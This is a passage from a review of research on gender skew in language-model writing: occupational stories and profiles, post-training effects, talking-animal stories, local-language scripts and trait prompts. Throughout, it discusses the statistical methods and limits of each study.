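Touileb and colleagues score models separately against the real distribution and a normative ideal, so readers can disagree about the ideal without disputing how far models depart from the real distribution. Publishing the raw share for each topic, rather than a single average deviation, has the same advantage because it lets readers apply whichever baseline they think is right.

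### Differences within a topic

Opposite skews can go unnoticed within a topic, just as they can within a whole collection. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, looked for this in chatbot advice. They collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investment and health posted on Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch, and made a male and a female version of each. For example, they added "for a woman" to a question about applying to medical school at 27.

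The researchers wanted to know whether one gender got more information. As a proxy they used Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the words in an answer are:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the fraction of the answer's words that are the word x. Entropy is higher when an answer has a larger vocabulary and uses its words more evenly. A model has a "gender entropy bias" on a question if the expected information differs between the two versions without good reason. The team added two other measures of vocabulary that depend less on length.

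The researchers first compared all the male and female answers within each of the four categories, using one answer to each version. Four models, four categories and three measures gave 48 tests, and one had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce two or three, so these tests provide no evidence of skew at the category level.

Next, the researchers asked each version of each question 50 times and tested each question separately. If gender made no difference, about 5% of questions would still cross the threshold. For GPT-4 Turbo, the entropy figure was close to that, at 3% to 9% depending on the category. But it was 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on jobs, 29% for DeepSeek-R1 on health and 38% for Llama 3 on health (34 of 89 questions, where chance would give four or five). The researchers describe such differences as rare, which fits GPT-4 Turbo but not Llama 3.

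Some differences appear in single questions but not in the category as a whole. They may cancel out, but this is less certain because the published percentages don't give the direction of each difference. The category tests could also easily have missed a modest difference between the genders. They compared all the male answers with all the female answers without pairing the two versions of each question, and answers vary greatly from question to question.

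The paper's abstract claims that differences are substantial for most questions, based on another method. GPT-4o read the two answers to each question and chose the more informative one. It picked a winner in at least 93% of pairs, but each version of a question had only one answer, and two answers to an identical question would usually differ too. The man's answer won more often in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and category, which looks like a consistent lean rather than differences that cancel out. However, the published pseudocode always puts the man's answer first, so a preference for the first text would produce the same pattern. Repeating the comparison in the opposite order would show which explanation is right.

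These results also show how an odds ratio can exaggerate skew. Among Llama 3's answers about investment, the woman's version won 31 times and the man's 106 times, a ratio of 0.29. The published odds ratio is 0.08, because the calculation treats the two sets of wins as separate samples, although both come from the same 137 pairs. The double counting hardly matters for a result this lopsided, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same questions, with 76 wins against 54, the published p-value is 0.01, while counting each pair once gives about 0.07.

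Entropy doesn't measure differences in the advice itself. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 3 listed jobs with higher median salaries for a man than for a woman who asked the same question, but two such answers could have the same entropy.

### Repetition, rare words and many tests

Repeating a prompt reveals much less about the topic than about how a model responds to that prompt, because the model may return to the same few ideas. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". If a model almost always names its clockmaker Elias, a thousand stories about clockmakers are closer to one piece of evidence about how it treats skilled trades than to a thousand independent ones.

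Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of stories, m is the number per prompt, and r is how similar stories from the same prompt are in their characters' gender, from 0 to 1. With 20 prompts, 50 stories per prompt and r = 0.5, the 1,000 stories give about as much information as 39 independent ones. Adding new prompt wordings increases that number far more than generating more stories from the same prompts.

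The problem is more serious for some models than others. Lum and colleagues searched 10,800 texts by Llama 2, an older model, for near-copies and found variety even in the most similar groups. Muthukumarana and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole combinations of model, country and storyteller, which keeps similar stories together. They also analyzed each of their five rounds of stories separately. For GPT-4.1, communal words were less common in stories for sons in every round, but the log-rate ratio for agentic words ranged from about −0.02 to +0.03, so a study with a single round could have reported a skew in either direction.

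Small samples also inflate measures that drop the minus sign. If a model truly splits every topic evenly, the average absolute deviation across samples of 30 stories per topic will still be about 7 points, because chance differences in either direction count as skew. Averaging signed deviations avoids this because random errors cancel out.

Rare words make ratios unstable. In the bedtime stories, career words were 112% more frequent for sons, by far the largest difference in the study, with a margin of error from about 65% to 174%. But the list had only eight words, which appeared 320 times in 62,711 stories, or about once every 200 stories. Three of the models never used any of them. The difference may be real, but it applies only to these eight words, not to mentions of work in general.

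A ratio can't be calculated when the count in its denominator is zero. Shieh and colleagues compared how often each name went to a character who needed help and to one who was in charge. In stories about school, Ahmed was the struggling student 134 times and never the star student. The usual remedy is to add a small number to both counts, but the result then depends on that number. Adding 1 gives a ratio of 135, and adding 0.5 gives 269.

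Testing many topics produces false alarms. With 106 occupations and a threshold of 0.05, about five would appear skewed even if none were. The Holm correction, which both Finkley and colleagues and Muthukumarana and colleagues used, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 106 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/106, the next below 0.05/105, and so on until one fails. This reduces false alarms but makes modest skews harder to detect. It also doesn't correct the size of the largest measured skew, which is probably inflated by chance and likely to be smaller in a new set of stories.

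### Short tests and realistic tasks

All these measures describe the texts a researcher collected, but developers often want to draw conclusions about other texts. Many standard bias tests cover only a few words. Lum and colleagues examined whether such tests predict skew in longer writing. They call the evaluation of longer writing RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

Like the GPT-3 test, their short test compared next-word probabilities, here after phrases such as "accountant is". It covered 20 mostly male occupations and 20 mostly female ones. For the same occupations, they also had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, personas of people using an AI product, and short passages for English learners. They collected at least 30 texts for each combination of occupation, task and model, and labelled each text by whether most of its gendered pronouns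 were male or female.

The team calculated three measures for every task: the average absolute gap between the shares of men and women, the average signed gap, and the share of characters who fit the stereotype for their occupation minus the share who go against it. If the short test were a good substitute for the long tasks, it would rank models in a similar order. The nine rank correlations between them (three measures for three long tasks) averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the short test picked the 13-billion-parameter version as the least biased. Only three of the nine long-task measurements agreed, as many as expected by chance.

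This is weaker evidence of no relationship than it may seem. The correlations rest on only seven of the study's nine models, because the short test needs word probabilities that were unavailable for GPT-4 and Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and a moderately useful short test could easily miss that threshold. Errors in counting pronouns also weaken any correlation. The result still puts the burden of proof on anyone who substitutes a short test for a long one.

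The short test itself seems to be part of the problem. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for Llama 2, scores varied more between versions of the short test than between versions of any long task. But the long tasks, though more realistic, also disagreed with one another. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises, although all three covered the same occupations. A model's skew on a topic can therefore depend on the kind of text as well as the subject. Lum and colleagues conclude that a teacher who worries about the gender mix in classroom examples should test the model on those examples and not rely even on the study's language exercises.

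## Gender in stories and profiles about work

When recent models write about a worker of unstated gender, they usually make the worker a woman. Chen and colleagues collected 7,950 story openings about 106 occupations from each model, and women were typically the main characters in 65% to more than 80% of a model's stories.

Women led at least 80% of the stories in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. In any single model, the median share of men was below 20%, so women led more than 80% of the stories in at least half of the 106 occupations. The 35 are therefore probably the occupations that passed 80% in all ten models. Many of these were not traditional women's jobs. Lawyers and emergency medical workers, whom people rate as neutral or slightly male, were also mostly women.

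Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* found a similar mix in stories by ChatGPT. Almost all characters in jobs that people associate with women were women, far more than human bias would predict. Most doctors were also women, but some jobs that people associate with men, especially blue-collar ones, stayed male.

### More women in the same order

Models differ both in how many women they add and in how closely their ranking of the occupations follows each baseline, as three of the ten models show:

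| Model | Men's share compared with labour statistics | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14 points | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −18 points | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29 points | 0.56 | 0.64 |

A model can write about far too many women and still rank occupations as stereotypes would predict, because a general shift towards women need not change the order of the occupations. The size of the shift doesn't determine the ranking. In the table, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B removes twice as many men as Gemma 2 2B does and follows the stereotyped order almost as well, while Gemini 1.5 Pro has a middling shift and follows it least.

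The finding that models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the real workforce is less certain than the finding that they write about too many women. The two tau values differ by only 0.03 to 0.12. Gemma 2 2B puts about 87% of pairs of occupations in the same order as people's ratings do, and about 83% in the same order as the labour statistics. The official categories are broader than the job titles in the prompts, and this mismatch could explain some of the gap. The difference is in the same direction for all ten models, but seven of them come from Google, and any flaw in the two baselines would affect all ten results.

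### Testing post-training as the cause

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the surplus of women, perhaps because developers tried to correct an older bias towards men. To test this, they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 without post-training. Men were the protagonists in 82% of its stories.

That comparison can't isolate post-training, because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and older than GPT-4o and learned from different text. GPT-2 XL also handles the prompt differently, since a model without post-training continues a request as if it were any other piece of text. Comparing one model before and after post-training would hold its size, design and original training text constant. Few companies publish the earlier version, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, and two teams have used them.

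In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied the first OLMo 7B and its training data, Dolma. In a sample of Dolma, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The team then collected about three million responses from three versions of the model: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

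Women made up an even smaller share of the people in the base model's text than in Dolma. Training on example answers brought their share closer to that of the real workforce, but after preference training they were overrepresented in most occupations. In architecture and engineering, women's share was 7 points below Dolma's in the base model, 21 points above after training on example answers, and 51 points above after preference training. Construction and extraction stayed comparatively male, with women's share going from 7 points below Dolma's to 5 and then 10 points above.

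Gadhia and colleagues repeated the test on the 7B version of OLMo 3, with 15 occupations. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers as in the base model. They were 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An odds ratio of 3.14 would turn an even split into 76% women. The study shows a rise over the base model, but it can't show that the later stages added to it, because the margins of error for the first stage (1.72 to 3.11) and the last (2.14 to 4.62) overlap heavily.

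Gender stereotypes about jobs persisted here too. Across all versions of OLMo 3 combined, the odds that a secretary was a woman were on the order of a thousand times higher than the odds that a carpenter was.

Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers in both studies gave the base model an unfinished text to continue and gave the later versions a question or an instruction. Any change between the base model and the first post-trained version could therefore come partly from the difference in prompts. The prompt style stayed the same in the later steps, including the preference training of the first OLMo, which brought the large rise from 21 to 51 points. That rise is the best available evidence that post-training itself can make women appear more often in the text.

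It is probably not the only cause, though. OLMo 3's base model already wrote about more women than labour statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations in the trial run, whereas the first OLMo's base model wrote about fewer. The two models were trained on different text, but the prompts may also matter. OLMo 3's prompt mentioned filling in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which draws attention to gender without specifying one.

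#### What the training data contain

Post-training could raise the share of women even if no developer intended it. In the preference data for the first OLMo, both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned male, with an imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training moves a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so it can make women more common in the model's text even when both sets lean male. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by retraining the model on altered data.

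The example answers are harder to connect to the result. Those used for the first OLMo were 61% male, which might explain a move towards balance but not a surplus of women. For OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues counted 7.7% more female words than male ones in about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. They conclude that neither figure explains the shift.

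However, their analysis of occupations labelled only the users' requests, not the answers. Training of this kind normally teaches a model to reproduce the answers, so the cause could still be in them. For instance, counting engineers in the requests would not show whether the example stories about engineers mostly had heroines. Even less information is available for commercial models. Mickel and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained GPT-4o-mini to identify the cause of that model's skew toward women.

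### How descriptions of women and men differ

Mickel and colleagues developed a method called GAS(P) to compare how models describe women and men when the prompt doesn't specify gender. They request biographies and personas by occupation alone, then infer each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". Separately, they request the same kinds of text about a woman or a man. For each occupation, they find the words that are significantly more common in descriptions of one gender.

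In GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers, when the model chose the person's gender, typical words for women included "empowered" and "young", and those for men included "startup" and "technical". When the prompt specified the gender, typical words for women included "awards" and "underserved", and those for men included "opensource" and "venture".

The last step tests whether the women a model chooses resemble the women it writes on request. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings are close together. For every word about the chosen women, it finds the nearest word about the requested women and averages those distances. It does the same with the requested men and subtracts:

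score = distance to words for requested women − distance to words for requested men

A negative score means the description is closer to that of a requested woman. In every occupation and model the team could test, when the model chose the gender itself, its descriptions of women were closer to those of requested women than its descriptions of men were. Gender was therefore related to the rest of the profile, rather than added at random to a neutral description of a doctor, for example.

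These differences persisted even though women outnumbered men in most occupations. GPT-4o-mini wrote about more women than the older GPT-3.5 did, and its descriptions of them were more like those it wrote when asked to describe women. Besides the words about empathy and yoga, "inspire", "prestigious", "diversity" and "advocate" were more common for women. "Woman" and "female" were also more common for women, but there was no matching group of words for men. This suggests that the models treat male workers as the default even when they write about fewer men.

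Mickel and colleagues consider many of these differences harmful. They argue, for example, that associating diversity with women makes it seem women's job to fix unfair institutions. That is an interpretation, and a reader might see nothing wrong with more awards for female engineers, but the wording differs either way. The closer match in GPT-4o-mini could also come from repetition. If a newer model reuses the same phrases more often, the women it chooses to write about and the women it is asked to write about will look more alike, even if the phrases are no more stereotyped. The method also excludes any occupation in which fewer than 10% of a model's texts are about one of the genders, so it can't describe the most lopsided jobs.

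A study of OLMo 3 measured how varied the content of stories was and found a different result. When the prompt stated the gender, each stage of post-training made stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women gained only 0.27 after the first stage and showed no clear gain over the base model after the later ones. The gap largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender open. The two studies are compatible because stories about women and men can be equally varied and still use different words.

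### One gender per occupation

*Generating the Modal Worker* examines profiles instead of stories. The researchers prompted each model with "Generate a profile for:" followed by an occupation "in the United States". The model had to fill in seven fields, including gender, so the researchers did not have to infer it. For each of 41 occupations, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each produced 10,000 profiles, and DeepSeek V3.1 produced 1,000. The researchers used US labour statistics for 2023 as the baseline.

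Most models gave nearly everyone in a typical occupation the same gender. Across occupations, the median share of the more common gender was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. A small preference for one gender in a model's probabilities can therefore lead it to choose that gender almost every time.

The majority gender in the models' text usually matched the majority in the real workforce. It differed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those, most of the people described were women. About 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women (59% to 100%). Three of the four also made most doctors and chemists women. Gemini made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce.

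The direction of the gender skew depends largely on the kind of work. Women were most over-represented in professional jobs such as engineer, software developer, author and biologist. They were less over-represented among nurses and childcare workers, because their share of those jobs was already high. Men were most over-represented in manual jobs. OLMo 3 shows a similar divide by education, even within the same occupation. Saying that a worker had been to university doubled the odds that the model would write about a woman.

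The audit's summary statistics are less consistent. A regression across all four models estimates that, in an occupation where 36% of workers are women, the models underrepresent women by about 6.1 percentage points. Separate regressions for each model estimate that GPT-4 overrepresents women by 10.7 points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9, while Gemini underrepresents them by 7.6, although Gemini reversed the real majority more often than any other model. A smooth curve fits poorly when most occupations are near 0% or 100% women, so the figures for individual occupations are more reliable.

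The real pay gap between men and women was mostly missing from the profiles. Across the occupations with suitable data, US men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. In the profiles written by three of the four models, the median gap was zero.

### Who helps and who needs help

Shieh and colleagues collected their 500,000 stories between August and November 2023, so their results are for an older generation of models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The stories covered 15 school subjects, 15 occupations and 20 situations between partners, friends or siblings. Each of these had one neutral prompt and one with unequal roles, such as a doctor who cares for a patient or a star student who helps a struggling one.

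The ratio of 1.07 for women, close to parity, comes from the neutral prompts and covers all three areas together. The prompts with unequal roles gave a clearer result. The team divided each group's share of the weaker roles by its share of the stronger ones:

subordination ratio = share of weaker roles / share of stronger roles

A value below 1 means that the group made up a larger share of the characters in the stronger role than in the weaker one. White women had a median ratio of 0.25 in school stories, so their share of the star students was four times their share of the struggling ones. In stories about work, White men had the advantage, with a ratio of 0.69, and women as a whole were more common in the weaker role. White women had a ratio of 0.73 in stories about relationships.

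In the work stories, the disadvantage for women fell mainly on those with names like Maria. John was in the stronger role 9,659 times and in the weaker one 2,872 times. Sarah was also in the stronger role more often, by 6,822 to 5,193, but Maria was in the stronger role only 333 times and in the weaker one 4,087 times. A researcher who compared only women and men would have seen a modest disadvantage for women and missed this difference between names.

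### Where the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found a large surplus of women, while *Generating the Modal Worker* found a modest one on average. Both used US labour statistics for 2023 as the baseline, so the baseline doesn't explain the difference. However, they tested different models and occupations, and one requested stories while the other requested profiles. The kind of text could matter a lot, because Lum and colleagues found almost no relationship between models' skew in stories and in personas, even for the same occupations.

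*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found almost no skew, with a difference of only about 2% between women and men across 25 occupations, though where there was a surplus it was usually of women. The way the researchers generated the stories may explain this. After they applied their method for reducing bias, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men in 21 of the 25 occupations. Even a model with no preference would split 24 independent stories exactly in half only about 16% of the time. Claude was therefore probably balancing the stories against each other, which it can't do when each story comes from a new conversation. If the stories written without the bias-reducing method were also balanced this way, the 2% difference is weak evidence of what a user who asks for one story would get.

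*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found the opposite skew, with models strongly favouring men when the prompt gave no further details about the character. The study varied psychological traits instead of occupations, so the most likely explanation for the difference is the subject of the prompt. The animal stories collected by Finkley and colleagues also have far more male than female characters. If post-training did teach models to write about more women, it may have done so mainly for people at work.

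Newer models may also vary gender more within some occupations. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared personas from 12 models and found that 98% of the nurses written by GPT-4o were women, while those written by GPT-5 were 86% women, 12% men and 2% non-binary people. Women were still concentrated in healthcare, creative work, marketing and media across all 12 models.

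## Gender in animal stories and other fiction

Language models write most of their fictional chief executives as women, but when they give a talking animal a gender, it is nearly always male. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models 30 times each for a CEO in the United States, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, 95% of the animals with a gender were male.

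### Talking animals

Human authors also gender animal characters differently from human ones. According to earlier research that Finkley and colleagues cite, female human characters became steadily more common in children's books during the twentieth century, while female animals did not.

Finkley and colleagues had six models continue a line about a talking animal's trip, using seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four destinations (river, farm, kitchen and store). In the 23,800 completions, 57.2% of the animals had neutral pronouns or none, 40.6% had masculine pronouns and 2.2% had feminine ones. The neutral pronoun was almost always "it", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

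The models differed greatly. The last column below counts only the animals with masculine or feminine pronouns:

| Writer | Neutral or none | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
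| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (survey) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

OLMo 3 rarely gave an animal a gender, but when it did, its mix of males and females was close to that of people. In 4,200 stories, Mistral wrote only nine female animals, all cats. GPT-5.1 made far more of its animals male than the older GPT-4o did.

Gender also varied by species. Birds had neutral pronouns or none in 96.3% of stories and cats in 81.7%, while 66.6% of dogs and 62.3% of bears were male. The models wrote 3,400 stories about each species, but only 19 of the dogs and 8 of the bears were female. More than half of the female animals were cats, and Claude was the only model that wrote at least one female of every species.

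The setting, like the temperature, had little effect on the share of animals that were female, which ranged from 1.6% in stores to 2.8% at the river. It was lower in kitchens (1.8%) than on farms (2.4%), the reverse of the stereotype. The male share varied more, from 31.6% at the river to 45.8% in stores, because neutral wording was less common in stores.

### How much rarer than in people's stories

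Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. This compares 13.4% in the reader survey with 2.2% in all the models' stories. But the survey used only the river, where the models' figure was 2.8%. The ratio also depends on whether the animals without a gender count:

| Stories compared | Female, people | Female, models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
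| All settings, all animals | 13.4% | 2.2% | 6.1 |
| River only, all animals | 13.4% | 2.8% | 4.8 |
| All settings, gendered animals only | 25.2% | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| River only, gendered animals only | 25.2% | 8.1% | 3.1 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting two numbers in such cases: how often a text states the attribute at all, and what share of those texts state each value. Multiplying the two gives each value's share of all texts. At the river, people gave the animal a gender about 1.55 times as often as the models did, and their gendered animals were about 3.1 times as likely to be female. Female animals were therefore about 4.8 times as common in people's texts. Most of that gap comes from which gender the models gave the animal, and the rest from how often they gave it none.

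Labelling errors have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the feminine labels are wrong at the river too, the models' real figure there is about 2.2%, and the ratio returns to 6. Because that error rate is rough, the data support only a range of about five to six when all animals are counted.

The survey's 1,327 respondents were readers of *The Pudding* who answered through social media or email for a chance to win merchandise, so they are not a sample of the general public either. Of these, 578 were women, 413 were men, 46 were non-binary and 290 did not give their gender. The published age groups leave out people in their twenties, who presumably make up most of the 346 respondents missing from those groups. The respondents' instructions also included a cover story that the models' prompts did not.

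The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) covers more than 800 animal characters in popular children's books, of whom 66.1% were "he" and 31.3% were "she". Among gendered animals, the female share was about 32% in the books, compared with 25% in the survey and 5% in the models' stories. Birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male in the books, while no animal was more often female in the survey.

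### Does neutral wording hide a masculine default?

Finkley and colleagues summarise their argument as "neutrality bites". If a model avoids gender in half its stories and writes about males in nearly all the others, a child who reads many of them will meet hardly any female animals. Avoiding gender seems fair because it doesn't assume that a bear is male, but the researchers call the result erasure. They argue that seeing a group in stories matters both to its members and to everyone else.

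Some results suggest that neutral wording replaces female characters in particular. The models used neutral wording most for birds and cats, the two animals that leaned least towards male in the survey. At the river, 98.7% of the models' birds had neutral pronouns or none, compared with 64.2% of people's.

Dogs don't fit this explanation. The models gave dogs a gender more often than people did: 35.9% of the models' dogs at the river were neutral or had no pronouns, compared with 43.3% of people's dogs in the survey. Only 0.6% of the models' dogs were female across all settings, compared with 12.7% of people's. Neutral wording can't have displaced the female dogs, because the models used less of it and made more dogs male. The more neutral models also didn't write fewer female animals. OLMo 3, the most neutral, had the second-highest share of female animals, and the two least neutral models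 were both below average.

A related argument is that readers imagine a neutral character as male anyway. The Pudding cites a 1987 study, "The Three Bears Are All Boys", of how mothers labelled gender-neutral picture-book characters. If parents still read this way, they may say "he" when reading aloud a story that uses "it".

Human-written fiction also leans masculine. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) hid the words "person" and "people" in sentences from novels and used RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, to predict replacements. The predictions were 14.9% masculine and 7.5% feminine in general fiction, and 11.4% and 5.1% in science fiction. More than half were neutral, and the predictions reflect RoBERTa's training text as well as the novels. The study didn't test readers, so it can't show whom people picture when they read "person".

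Translation can reveal a model's default gender. *ConGA* (2026) reports that two models mostly chose masculine forms when they translated gender-ambiguous English into a language that requires gender marking. For animals, the noun's grammatical gender may matter more than the model's default. In Spanish, for example, the word for a frog is always feminine.

#### The case for neutrality

*ProText* treats neutral wording as the intended behaviour when a text doesn't state someone's gender. In one of its examples, a user writes about a partner called Parker, and the model's summary calls the user "an individual". Guessing would risk misgendering a real person, but this concern is much weaker in fiction, because an invented bear has no gender for the model to get wrong.

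Neutrality has other advantages that do apply to fiction. It lets readers imagine the character as they like, and it can reduce the number of male characters. Only 11.5% of OLMo 3's animals were male, compared with 39.8% of people's. Male animals outnumbered female ones by 8 percentage points in OLMo 3's stories and by 63 in GPT-5.1's. But the smaller gap does little for someone who wants girls to find female characters in stories, because only 3.2% of OLMo 3's animals were female, compared with 1.8% of GPT-5.1's.

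Finkley and colleagues support inclusive language but don't think these stories are an example of it. The models used "it", which can make a talking pig seem like an object, and almost never used "they", which about 3% of survey respondents chose. The researchers would rather models spread their characters more evenly across genders and leave some ambiguous.

#### Safeguards as a possible cause

Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutrality as a safeguard against gender bias. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, calls this "our hypothesis" in a University of Washington news release (2026) and says outsiders can only "poke at" models that are largely proprietary. The study presents no evidence about how any developer trained a model to handle gender.

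The researchers chose animal stories partly because they assumed developers had not built safeguards for them, as they probably had for stories about doctors or flight attendants. Both guesses could be right if models learned to avoid gender in text about people and then did the same with animals. But ordinary English could also explain part of the pattern, since people, too, call birds "it" more often than other animals. Comparing OLMo 3 before and after post-training would directly test whether it learned to avoid gender during that stage, but Finkley and colleagues used only the finished model.

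### Scripts in local languages

A model's answers to direct questions about gender can differ from the gender patterns in what it writes. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked eight models who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household activities in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They then had the same models write media, such as scripts for short videos, podcasts and films, about a person from each country doing each job or activity. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, they used Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba as well as English.

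For comparison, the team surveyed 695 adults recruited through Facebook advertisements: 205 in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States. For jobs, the correlation with labour statistics was 0.95 for the American answers and 0.42 for the Indian ones. Most of the disagreement was about informal work, where official surveys tend to undercount women.

The direct answers of the five general-purpose models matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. When the eight models wrote media, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average, and the characters became more male:

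| Country and language | Male score, direct answers | Male score, media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The shifts in the last four rows were too small to rule out chance, so local languages don't always produce a large shift. Hausa had almost the same result as English. In these percentages, a character of unstated gender counts as half male, so a score near 50% could mean an even mix of male and female characters or many characters of unstated gender.

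The four English media scores agree to a tenth of a point, which would be rare for separate sets of 5,500 texts even if naming the country made no difference. The researchers may have pooled the English texts across countries. If so, the English scores would be weak evidence about any single country, but the large shifts in Hindi and Yoruba would remain.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models imitate film and television. Across the 22 roles, the five general-purpose models averaged 44% male in direct answers and 66% in media, while studies of film and television report about three male characters for every female one. This similarity doesn't prove that the models learned the skew from film and television, and the researchers did not trace the scripts to training data. There is some evidence that training text matters. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model with extra training on conversations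 mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, was the only model whose characters became more female in media.

The shift towards men was largest for roles that the models had described as women's. Playing with children went from 17% male in direct answers to 63% in media. Cooks shifted even more, but that result is less reliable because the Yoruba prompt confused "cook" with "police officer". Seven roles, including doctor, engineer and legislator, shifted towards women instead. Kazemi and colleagues explain that the direct answers for these roles were already so male that the share of men had little room to rise. The shift towards women also fits other studies, which found a surplus of women in stories about professional work.

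Instructions did not reliably correct the skew. With instructions to balance the genders or to avoid defaulting to a male protagonist, seven of the eight models overshot towards women. For GPT-5.1, the balancing instruction changed the correlation with the survey from 0.45 to −0.22, so the model tended to reverse the roles that people described. Asking for the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably bring the characters closer to the survey.

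### Personality traits

The subject of a story can be a personality instead of a job. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* covers 148,082 short stories by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts asked for words a three-year-old would understand but did not mention the child's gender, whereas Muthukumarana and colleagues requested stories for a daughter or son. The measure was the male share of all gendered words in a story minus the female share, so 0 is an even split and 1 means only male words.

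When the prompt gave no further details, the average gap was between 0.39 and 0.47 for four of the models, meaning about 70% of the gendered words were male. The smallest model, R1-7B, was close to even at −0.06, but readers rated its stories lowest. Adding a trait or a type of ending to the prompt, such as "caring", "reckless" or "bad ending", reduced the gap for the other four models to between 0.15 and 0.28.

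The researchers attribute this fall to the added traits, but the prompts with traits also required the story to be about humans, while the open prompts did not. Some of the open-prompt stories may therefore have been about animals, which models tend to make male.

Comparing one trait with another avoids this problem, because every prompt that named a trait asked for a human character. The researchers used psychological studies to sort the traits into stereotypically male and female ones. In GPT-4o's stories, the gap was 0.30 higher with a male trait than with a female one. The difference was 0.37 for the largest DeepSeek model and 0.03 for the smallest. These differences are more reliable than the published changes from the open prompts, because the changes for individual traits don't average to the overall change.

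Not every trait shifted the gender of stories in the stereotypical direction. For "reckless", a stereotypically male trait, 95% of GPT-4o's stories were more male than its open-prompt average. For "assertiveness", which is also stereotypically male, only 31% were. Across all models and traits, the shift matched the stereotype 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Positive traits tended to make stories more female even when the trait was stereotypically male.

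### Opposite skews in different models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten models from nine companies sentences with childlike spelling, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked them to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. The sentences came in 20 pairs, each with one stereotypically feminine and one stereotypically masculine sentence. They gave each model every sentence ten times. In three pairs, the writer's gender was explicit, as a check.

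Most answers followed the stereotype, but the exceptions went in different directions:

| Model | Feminine sentences given to boys | Masculine sentences given to girls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 28% |

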